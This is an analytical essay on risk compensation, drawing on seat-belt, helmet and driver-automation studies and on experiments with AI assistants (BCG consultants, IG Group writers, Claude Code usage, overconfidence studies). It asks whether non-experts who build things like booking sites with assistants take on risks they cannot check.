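Laws requiring seat belt use took effect on known dates, which makes before-and-after comparisons easier. Britain's law took effect at the end of January 1983. Harvey and Durbin, whose work Vrolix reviews, found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, but deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. They warned that something other than the law might explain the increases.

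William Evans and John Graham studied all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and estimated that belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8 per cent. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 8.7 per cent among pedestrians and 14.3 per cent among cyclists. These percentages are not directly comparable, because far fewer cyclists than car occupants die on American roads. Evans and Graham rejected homeostasis but saw some evidence of offsetting behaviour.

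John Adams, a prominent critic of safety laws, took the British figures as evidence that belted drivers endanger other people. He compared injuries to pedestrians and cyclists from vehicles that the law covered with those from vehicles it did not cover, and found that the covered vehicles' share of fatal crashes had grown. Shannon and Szatmari replied that accounting for how far each kind of vehicle travelled removed part of the difference. Dulisse then reanalysed both studies and argued that they had underestimated the effect. He estimated that 7 to 13 per cent more pedestrians and cyclists were injured. If Dulisse is right, Adams was right that belted drivers endanger other people, but an increase of that size does not come close to showing that belts save nobody.

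### How individual drivers respond

Studies of individual drivers can show whether a person speeds up after putting on a belt, which national statistics cannot. In a study that Vrolix describes, Janssen followed drivers along 105 kilometres of Dutch motorway. Those who did not normally wear a belt drove faster when he had them wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers continued to drive faster and were more inclined to follow closely. On a go-kart track, Streff and Geller also found that people who first drove without a belt sped up after putting one on.

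Evans cites field and test-track studies in which belts made no observable difference to how people drove. He estimates that $f$ for belts lies between −0.1 and 0.2, which means that belted drivers lose at most a tenth of the expected safety gain, and the belt might even remind some of them to be careful. A belt reduces a driver's chance of dying by 40 to 50 per cent, so a driver could go somewhat faster and still be much safer. The go-kart and motorway results are therefore compatible with a small offset.

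Drivers seem to respond more when a change affects how the car handles. In an experiment by Evans and Herman, people waited in a stationary car and indicated the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. The researchers could adjust how quickly the waiting car accelerated. Better acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but drivers gave up 74 per cent of that gain by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter.

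Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm compared Munich taxi drivers who were randomly assigned cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during a hard stop. Drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no clear change in the total. They also drove faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Evans points out that the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, though by less than engineers had expected.

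A measure can also make people feel safer without making them much safer. Herms compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. People who choose a painted crossing may differ from those who don't, but Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. A tidy, working booking site could give the shop owner the same kind of confidence.

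### The dispute over helmets

Cycle helmets are easier to study than national safety rules, because researchers can ask the same person to ride with and without one. Adams and his co-author Mayer Hillman argued that helmets make cyclists feel safer and ride more dangerously, which could cancel the benefit. Opponents of compulsory helmets have relied on this argument. They can accept that a helmet protects the head in a crash and need only show that wearing one changes how people ride.

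The most striking evidence for risk compensation comes from a computer game. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people that they would wear an eye tracker, and mounted it on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for the rest. Each person then inflated 30 balloons on a screen. Every pump earned pretend money, but if a balloon burst, the player lost everything earned on it. On balloons that did not burst, helmet wearers averaged 40.40 pumps and cap wearers 31.06. The helmet offered no protection in the game, so Gamble and Walker suggested that it had unconsciously reminded people of safety and made them bolder in general.

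The helmet group took more risk by pumping more, but probably played better. The balloons burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps. If every point was equally likely, a player who always stopped at 40 pumps would earn an average of 27.5 units per balloon, compared with 23.5 for one who always stopped at 31.

Radun and Lajunen (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, object that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and spent time fitting the headgear, so they could have influenced people without meaning to. Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different game. Players chose between a gamble paying 11 cents or nothing and a safer option with the same average payout. Helmet wearers did not make riskier choices overall, although recordings of brain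 activity suggested that they exercised less control over their decisions.

This failure to replicate is weak evidence against the original result. The game was different, and an experiment with 20 people in each group would fail to detect an effect the size of Gamble and Walker's slightly more than half the time. Still, a result from one laboratory needs a successful replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

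Experiments on real bicycles give the theory less support. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg, 2011) describes an experiment in which 35 cyclists in Oslo rode downhill with and without a helmet. Regular wearers rode more slowly without one, while the others rode at the same speed either way. The researchers concluded that regular wearers compensate for wearing a helmet by riding faster.

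Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reply that slowing down without a helmet does not prove that people speed up when they first put one on. Regular wearers may have started riding faster years ago, or they may feel uneasy without something they are used to. A later Norwegian experiment gave cyclists who did not routinely wear helmets time to get used to them and still found no difference in speed.

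Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One was the balloon experiment. In the other, Walker measured how much room drivers left when they overtook him, so the study concerned drivers' behaviour rather than the helmet wearer's. Olivier and Walter reanalysed his data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (2013) and found no link between wearing a helmet and drivers passing within a metre.

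The count of 18 to two makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Many of the studies compared people who wear helmets with people who do not, and cautious people may be more likely to wear them, which could hide an effect of the helmet itself. Only three studies measured the same cyclists without a helmet and then with one, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues found no support for compensation in those either. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023) concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour.

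### When to expect compensation

The mixed results make more sense if people compensate for some safety measures but not others. In *Risky business*, a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund describes compensation as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. He proposed that this is more likely when people notice the measure, are affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and are free to do so.

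The shop owner meets all four conditions. She can see the assistant working, it removes steps that would have stopped her, she wants a booking site, and no manager has to approve it. The office workers in Dillon and colleagues' Copilot experiment had less freedom to take on different work. By the same reasoning, a safeguard she never notices should not make her less careful. If an assistant blocked strangers from her customer database by default without telling her, she would have no reason to take more risks elsewhere.

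Evans adds that drivers respond mainly to changes they can feel on an ordinary trip, such as better brakes, and much less to belts or airbags, which matter only in an unlikely crash. An assistant is more like the brakes, since users notice the difference every time they open it. That is a reason to expect a larger response to assistants than to helmets, although users mostly notice that the work has become easier.

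Adaptive cruise control is a closer comparison because it takes over part of the task. It keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front, but the versions in these studies could not detect stationary vehicles. In a simulator study by Nilsson, described by Vrolix, drivers using it hit a stationary queue more often than drivers without it, even though they knew its limits. When Stanton and colleagues made the system fail, four of 12 drivers hit the car in front. Rudin-Brown and Parker tested 18 drivers on a closed track and found that they responded to brake lights within a safe time about a third less often when using the system.

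These drivers knew how to brake but had trouble noticing in time that they had to. An outsider using an assistant may not know what to do even after noticing a problem.

A navigation app can lead a novice hiker to a place she could not have reached with her own skills, such as a winter ridge where she cannot judge whether the snow is safe. If she carries a satellite beacon, she can at least call for help. A rise in rescues would not by itself show that such tools had made hiking more dangerous, because more people might be going out, or people in trouble might find it easier to call for help. An analyst would need to know how many hikes people took and how often those hikes went wrong.

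### More attempts at a lower rate of harm

The same arithmetic applies to assistants. In an invented example, people make 100 attempts at some kind of work and 10 per cent end in harm. An assistant reduces the rate to 4 per cent. If $N$ is the number of attempts and $p$ the chance of harm in each, total harm rises only if

$$N_{\text{after}}\,p_{\text{after}} > N_{\text{before}}\,p_{\text{before}}.$$

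With these numbers, people would have to make more than 250 attempts before total harm exceeded the original 10 cases. This suggests that people can use a much safer tool far more often without increasing total harm.

But the calculation holds only if the new attempts are as safe as the old ones. If people instead add 100 attempts at work they cannot check, and these keep the 10 per cent rate, harm rises above its original level after the first 60.

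| | Attempts | Harmful results | Successful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| With the assistant, same tasks | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| 100 more attempts, all at 4% | 200 | 8 | 192 |
| 100 more attempts, the new ones at 10% | 200 | 14 | 186 |

In the last row, total harm is 40 per cent higher than before the assistant, even though the average rate has fallen from 10 to 7 per cent. On Evans's scale, $f$ is about −1.7, which is an offset of 167 per cent. A company that reported only harm per attempt would show an improvement.

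People also get 96 more successful results than before the assistant, along with four more harmful ones. This comparison makes the expansion look better than it is, because it includes the improvement on the old tasks. The new attempts alone produced 90 successes and ten harmful results, so they are worthwhile only if the harm from one bad result is less than nine times the benefit of one success. That is very likely true for a hobby website, but it may not be for a site that holds medical records.

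The calculation also depends on what people would have done without the assistant. If they would have done nothing, all 90 successes are new. If they would have hired professionals who cause harm in 2 per cent of tasks, the same 100 tasks would have produced 98 successes and two harmful results, and the assistant's main benefit would be lower cost.

The harm in this example rises because people attempt different work, even if nobody becomes careless. Most of the traffic studies looked at how people drove, but researchers have also used a broader version of the theory. Vrolix notes that Orr expanded Peltzman's idea of driving intensity to include driving more in dangerous weather and being more willing to let teenagers drive. Scope expansion is more like those choices than like speeding.

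### Where the comparison with cars fails

An assistant is not a safety device, and people may take on more work with one simply because it makes the work cheaper, just as cheaper petrol would increase driving without making anyone feel safer. The two causes suggest different remedies. Accurate information about the risk might change the shop owner's mind if she builds her site because she thinks the assistant has taken care of security. But if she builds it because the alternative costs too much, she may already understand the risk and go ahead anyway.

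Drivers also get more feedback than the shop owner does. A driver who brakes too late feels the car slide, and a near miss may make her more careful on the next trip. In Wilde's theory, experience of accidents eventually changes how much risk people perceive, which limits how far they stray from their target level of risk. If the shop owner never hears about a leak, it can't change how much risk she perceives.

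Peltzman's model has a similar weakness here. His drivers knowingly give up some safety for something they value more, but a person who badly underestimates the risk can make a choice she would reject if she knew the facts. Klebelsberg's model of objective and subjective safety, which Vrolix also covers, fits the shop owner better. In it, danger grows when people's sense of safety rises faster than their actual safety, as at the painted crossings.

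Finally, a driver who speeds risks her own life as well as other people's. The shop owner benefits from the booking site, but her customers suffer much of the harm if their phone numbers leak. She therefore has less reason than a driver to be cautious, even if she estimates the risk correctly.

### Tests with automation and AI

There is much less evidence about AI than about cars, and some of it concerns the related problem of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses this bias and describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The first result supports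 the idea that people review work less when reviewing it takes more effort. But the researchers chose the task, so the experiment could not show whether AI leads people to choose riskier work.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested risk-taking itself in three experiments. Their main result was that automation made people take fewer risks, contrary to the simple prediction. As automation took over more of the task, people felt less in control and became more cautious. When it was more reliable, they felt more in control and were more willing to take risks.

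An agent that builds a whole booking site and rarely makes an obvious mistake is both highly automated and apparently reliable, so the two effects would pull the shop owner in opposite directions. To find out which is stronger, researchers could offer such an agent to a randomly chosen half of a group of shop owners, count how many in each half launch their own site, and hire a security tester to examine each site.

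## How good outsiders' work is with an assistant

The quality of a booking site that an outsider builds with an assistant depends on what the assistant can do by itself and on what the outsider adds or spoils. Three experiments and one large analysis of usage records, covering business advice, data analysis, article writing and programming, help separate the two. Their models date from April 2023 to April 2026, and the newest are far more capable than the oldest.

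### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. The consultants were working in their own field, so their results give a useful baseline. The "frontier" separates tasks on which AI improves people's work from tasks on which it makes the work worse. It is "jagged" because two tasks that a consultant finds equally hard may fall on opposite sides. The earlier example of a user who could not tell one bad task from nine good ones rests on the same idea.

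The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training session. Both AI groups used GPT-4 as OpenAI offered it at the end of April 2023.

About half of the consultants did work that suited GPT-4. Their 18 tasks included inventing a new shoe, dividing its market into segments and writing the press release. Graders gave the work an average of 4.4 out of 10 when consultants had no AI, 5.7 when they had GPT-4 and 5.9 when they had GPT-4 and training. Consultants with AI also completed more tasks and worked faster. Those who had done worst on an earlier test without AI gained the most.

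The other half had to decide which of a fictional company's three brands its chief executive should invest in. They received a spreadsheet, which looked complete, and interview notes, which contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

| | Correct answers | Average time | Quality of argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
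| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The graders scored each recommendation only on how clear, coherent and persuasive it was, without knowing the right answer. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. A chief executive who judged the recommendations by the quality of their arguments would have preferred those from the group that was wrong most often.

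That group had also been warned not to rely heavily on GPT-4 for this kind of problem. The warning was part of a training session of about half an hour, described in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023). Participants also learned how to prompt GPT-4 and saw an example of it failing at reasoning, then practised on a task they had just completed. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident in their own ability to use the tool.

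The evidence that training did harm is weak. If training had no effect, a difference this large between the two GPT-4 groups would still turn up about 8 per cent of the time. The session also combined a warning with lessons in using the tool, so the experiment cannot show what a warning alone would do. In this experiment, the warning did not bring people back to the accuracy they would have had without AI.

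Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one task outside the frontier, and they designed it to mislead the model, so we can't infer from the result how often people meet such tasks at work. They also note that any task outside the frontier may fall inside it when the next model comes out, and the brand question may well be inside it by now.

The 84.5 per cent is the most important number for outsiders. These consultants lost accuracy with the assistant because they were good at the task without it. Suppose an assistant is right half the time on some kind of question, and everyone accepts its answers. A consultant who would have been right 85 per cent of the time loses 35 percentage points, while an outsider who would have been right 10 per cent of the time gains 40. The outsider has good reason to be pleased with the assistant, even though half of her answers are wrong.

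### Consultants doing data science

For *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 986 BCG consultants work that data scientists normally do, in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the other half to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Both groups received brief training in their tools. As a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the work without AI.

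There were three tasks, and each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two:

- **Coding:** write a program in the language Python that cleans and combines two messy sets of sales data and finds the top five customers.
- **Statistics:** correct a flawed analysis plan of the kind an AI might produce, interpret charts and calculate probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past football results to work out how predictable each match was.

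The researchers designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT was a useful guide but gave a wrong answer on its own. The table shows how many percentage points each group fell below the data scientists' average.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 below | 14 below | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 18 (17 in the paper's main table) |

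These are large gains for people who had access to the tool for an afternoon. Consultants with ChatGPT also finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner. Only 487 people completed both tasks, but similar shares dropped out of each group, and the coding gain is still between 47 and 56 points after allowing for the dropouts. BCG and OpenAI employed most of the authors, and BCG paid Wiles as a consultant during the experiment.

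Wiles and colleagues write that the assisted consultants did as well as the data scientists on coding. They base this on a difference that was not statistically significant, but only about 30 data scientists did that task, so the estimate is imprecise. The results are consistent with the consultants scoring anywhere from 30 points lower to very slightly higher. The data scientists also worked without AI, and they might have done better with it.

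The coding score is also limited because it gives credit for each of ten steps a person got right, with more for harder steps, even if the final answer is wrong. Only five of the 167 people with ChatGPT who submitted the coding task found the correct five customers, and nobody without ChatGPT did. The time limit partly explains this, and an unfinished program is easy to recognise. But a program that runs to the end with one wrong step still prints five customers, and a manager who wants to send them a gift can't see which step went wrong.

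The consultants' existing knowledge probably helped them a great deal. In BCG's own report on the experiment, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) point out that most consultants know the basics of cleaning data from tools that need no programming. They had a good idea of what correct output should look like. The task also came with detailed rules for handling missing, duplicate and junk entries, because the researchers wanted to test whether people could produce working code, not whether they knew which cleaning steps to take.

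With that help, consultants who had never written code reached 84 per cent of the data scientists' coding score, compared with 29 per cent for similar people without ChatGPT. The shop owner would be in their position if somebody gave her a list of the access rules a booking site needs and she only had to get them turned into code.

The prediction task gave people less guidance, since they had to choose their own method. On this task, consultants who had never coded gained about 9 points from ChatGPT, too little to distinguish from no gain, while competent coders gained about 27. The difference could be due to chance, but Sack and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. GPT-4 tended to get the goal wrong when someone pasted in the whole problem, and people who program are used to breaking a problem into parts they can check one by one.

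The consultants did not measurably learn any data science. Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it earlier did no better overall than the group that had not. People who had done the coding task scored no higher on the assessment than people who had not, so this much practice left them no better equipped to check the next program. They had only ninety minutes, and nobody had told them to expect a test, so longer use might teach more.

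They also became worse at judging ChatGPT. The researchers asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven new problems, including four that it almost never got right, such as choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. For those four, the people who had just used ChatGPT gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher than those who had not.

Consultants who began the experiment with an inflated view of ChatGPT still benefited from using it, at least on tasks where its help was mostly good. On the coding task they gained 47 points, against 51 for the rest. They gained 16 points against 25 on statistics, and 13 against 21 on prediction. Those last two gaps are larger, but the data are too noisy to rule out chance.

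### Planning an article and writing one

BCG's consultants all had the same occupation, so their results cannot show how an assistant's help varies with how close a person's usual work is to the task. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared three occupations at IG Group, a British online trading company, in 2024. The participants were 12 web analysts, who regularly wrote articles for the company's site; 26 marketing specialists, who did related work but did not write such articles; and 40 technologists, including software developers and data scientists.

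Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the average grades, out of 5, that IG executives gave people from different occupations who planned and then wrote an article about investing. Within each occupation, a randomly selected group could use the company's own AI tool, as it stood in 2024.

| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
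| Planning without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Planning with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

In planning, AI closed the gap completely. All three occupations did better with it than the web analysts did without it. In writing, the marketing specialists caught up with the web analysts, but the technologists finished half a point behind. Technologists without AI scored 3.38, so the tool had barely improved their articles. (Harvard Business Review gives the technologists' two writing scores the other way round from Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, but the difference is negligible either way.)

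Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between people in an occupation and people outside it. They found that this point depends on both the person's distance from the occupation and the kind of task.

Rand reports that participants took an average of 22 minutes to write with the AI tool and 87 without it. If the technologists saved a similar amount of time, they could write several articles in the time one used to take, at the same quality as without the tool. This is the unfavourable case in the earlier calculation of harm, in which attempts take less time but the rate of bad results stays the same.

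Since everyone had the same tool, the difference in quality must have come largely from how people prompted it and what they did with its drafts. In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report from interviews that the technologists treated the article like technical documentation. They removed phrases they saw as marketing spin, cut articles below the length that does well in search engines, and deleted the lines that invite a reader to act. One data scientist admitted that he "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'".

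Some technologists reviewed the AI's work conscientiously but applied the standards of their own field, which were wrong for this task. According to Harvard Business Review, many other technologists pasted in the tool's suggestions unchanged because they could not tell which to keep.

Candelon and colleagues found something similar in BCG's 2023 experiment, even among people working in their own field. On the shoe tasks, the further a consultant's final text departed from GPT-4's draft, the worse it tended to be. Each additional 10 per cent of departure was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. This is a correlation, and perhaps weaker writers edited more. Revision helps if the person can tell the good parts of a draft from the bad, but the finding is still a reason to doubt the common advice to always revise what an assistant produces.

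Three things could explain why planning turned out so differently from writing. Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, told Rand that planning follows a template, which suits technologists, while writing is less structured. Another possible reason is that a plan is easier to judge, since a person only has to recognise whether a topic and outline are good enough. Or the tool may have been so good at planning that its users had little to add. With AI, all three occupations' plans scored between 4.05 and 4.18, as we would expect if the tool had done most of the work. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the tool's ability is what mattered, a better model should help outsiders with writing too. If the user's judgement is what mattered, a better model will help less as long as people keep making its drafts worse when they edit them.

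The study is small. If half of the 12 web analysts had the tool, outsiders were compared with only six people, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the two groups are equal. The grades also covered clarity and competent writing, and an article could do well on both and still mislead a reader about an investment.

### Occupation and expertise in Claude Code

Usage records are much larger than any experiment and involve newer models. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

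A language model inferred the user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary in the roughly 70 per cent of sessions that had enough evidence. People in software occupations did only slightly better than everyone else. Of their sessions that changed code, 34 per cent ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, compared with 29 per cent for other occupations. At least partial success was almost equally common, at 89 and 88 per cent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success.

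Knowledge of the particular problem made a bigger difference. The language model also rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. This rating is separate from occupation and programming skill. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and who notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. She counts as an expert at that task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

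| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind and estimated value, in the same month and on the same subject, by people in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement is between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to bring most of the benefit.

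"Verified success" is a weaker measure than its name suggests. A session qualifies if a language model judges from the transcript that the user achieved her goal, and if there is also at least one firm sign that she did, such as tests that pass, a saved version of the code that matches the request, or the user saying that the result works.

All of these checks are proxies for the quality of the work. A session that produced a data-leaking booking site could count as a verified success because the calendar passed its tests. Anthropic also says it cannot observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

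The measure can also miss good work. About a third of the software group's coding sessions count as verified successes, but some of the others succeeded in part, and some may have succeeded without leaving firm evidence in the transcript. Managers had the highest rate of all, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because they tend to tell Claude when they got what they asked for.

The near-equality between occupations therefore applies only to success that shows up within the session. Programmers could be much better than outsiders at preventing leaks, and the result would look the same if both groups were equally good at getting a site to take bookings. This is a real possibility because, on average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. For example, when an outsider asks for a page that shows tomorrow's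 bookings, the agent decides who else can load it unless she thinks to ask.

The way expertise was rated also probably exaggerates its link to success. A language model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify. A person who asks for tests looks more expert and is also more likely to end the session with passing tests, which count towards verified success. A session that goes badly might also make its user look less knowledgeable than she is. Partial success depends less on firm evidence, and its gap is smaller in relative terms, 77 per cent against 91 or 92. The true advantage of knowing the problem is probably closer to that gap than to the doubling in verified success.

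A single rating also hides differences in expertise within a session. The shop owner would be an expert on her cancellation rules and a novice on database permissions, but she would get one score for both.

### What makes the difference

Two of these results seem to conflict. BCG consultants who had never written code scored fairly close to professional data scientists on coding, while IG's technologists got almost nothing from AI when they wrote articles. Both groups were working outside their occupations, and the technologists were surely more familiar with software than the average consultant.

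The difference comes from what each group knew about the result. The consultants had used clean data before and had written rules to follow. IG's technologists had little idea of what a marketing article has to do for its readers. The marketing specialists did know, and they matched the web analysts without having practised the craft. Distance from a field seems to matter mainly because people further away are less likely to have this knowledge. That would also explain why occupation predicted so little in Claude Code and knowledge of the problem predicted more.

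Even people who know a problem well can miss errors that are hard to see. The consultants who chose the wrong brand were doing familiar work that most of them could do unaided. They went wrong because the spreadsheet looked complete and GPT-4's reasoning sounded convincing, so nothing prompted them to go back to the interview notes. In the data science experiment, consultants would have seen an error message if their program had crashed, but not if it had counted the same customer twice.

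| Work with an assistant | Did they know what a good result looks like? | Would an important error show? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants cleaning data | Yes, with written rules | Crashes would, wrong totals often would not | Most steps right, final answer rarely right |
| Marketing specialists writing articles | Yes | Mostly | As good as the web analysts |
| Technologists writing articles | No | Not to them | Little better than without AI |
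| Consultants choosing a brand | Yes | No | Worse than without AI |

The entries in the middle two columns are judgements about the tasks, since none of the researchers varied these conditions on purpose. An experiment could vary them by giving half of a group of outsiders a description of a good result, and by planting some visible errors and some hidden ones.

Some work also demands more than judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology procedures. The share who completed the core tasks did not differ significantly between those with AI models of the time (5.2 per cent) and those with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

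The shop owner is in much the same position with her calendar as IG's marketing specialists, and she can expect a good result. If the calendar books two customers for the same hour, she will find out when they both arrive. She depends entirely on the assistant for the access rules, although a model from late 2026 may well write them without being asked.

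## Why users do not notice that they cannot check

The shop owner would run less risk in relying on an assistant for the access rules if she knew she was doing so. She could hire a security tester for a day or keep customers' phone numbers off the site. But people take such steps only when they notice a gap in their own judgement, and several things make this gap hard to notice.

### How people rate their own results

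Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once per problem. On average, participants got 13.0 problems right but believed they had got 16.5. More than half described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

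A second experiment, with 452 people, added a group without AI and promised everyone extra pay for an accurate estimate.

| | Correct answers (of 20) | Own estimate | Confidence when right (of 100) | Confidence when wrong (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 86 | 83 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 78 | 73 |

In this experiment, people who used ChatGPT and people who did not both overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so the experiment gives little support to the popular view that AI makes people overconfident. The first experiment had suggested that it does, but its comparison group came from an older study by other researchers.

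ChatGPT also did not help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Between a right answer and a wrong answer of their own, people were more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time with ChatGPT and 61 per cent without it, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Their calibration, the match between how confident they were and how often they were right, was poor with or without ChatGPT.

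The two groups may make the mistake for different reasons, though. Participants in the first experiment thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17 or 18 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65 in 100 trial runs. Someone who believes the assistant is nearly always right, and who accepts its answers, will naturally believe her own answers are nearly always right.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concluded that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". "Brings" is too strong, because the correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so technical understanding accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people who overrate their logic may overrate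 their knowledge of AI too.

People do not always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and all five experimental groups guessed too low on average. The group that had only an AI assistant underestimated their scores by 0.53 points and the group without AI by 0.93, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

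A study of event planning is closer to the shop owner's problem because something was missing from the AI's work. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan occasions such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had deleted a key step. People who used it wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the AI's plan thoroughly and left out important information. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose who received the AI's plan, and receiving it raised people's confidence in their own planning as well as in the AI.

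Most adults have organised a dinner, so these participants had a fair chance of spotting the gap. Even so, an omission is hard to catch because the page contains no wrong sentence to question. The shop owner's missing access rule is harder to notice because she has never seen a complete list of what that kind of work requires.

### When there is always an answer

People often realize they don't know something when no answer comes to mind. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially in novices.

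*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI can answer for them. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer. One question asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The AI's answer was a Fiat 500, but the car is a Toyota Aygo.

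When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while people with access to it answered 9.2 per cent correctly. Only one of the experiments measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Those figures come from questions and a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, that the researchers chose so that the AI would nearly always be wrong. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's car but often got the others right. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often assistants err in ordinary use. Participants also couldn't have known that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. It is reasonable to feel more confident after reading an answer from an assistant that is usually right.

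The AI's answers replaced most of people's doubt. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent with it. Some people using AI must also have abandoned answers they would have got right, since the AI group attempted more questions but got fewer correct.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In a later experiment, the researchers paid ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one, and repeated this rule before every question. People with AI then consulted it less and answered 16 per cent of questions correctly instead of 11. But they declined to answer only 8 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for people without AI under the same rule. Marcoccia and her co-authors acknowledge that nobody has tested whether doubt disappears to the same extent when the AI is mostly right.

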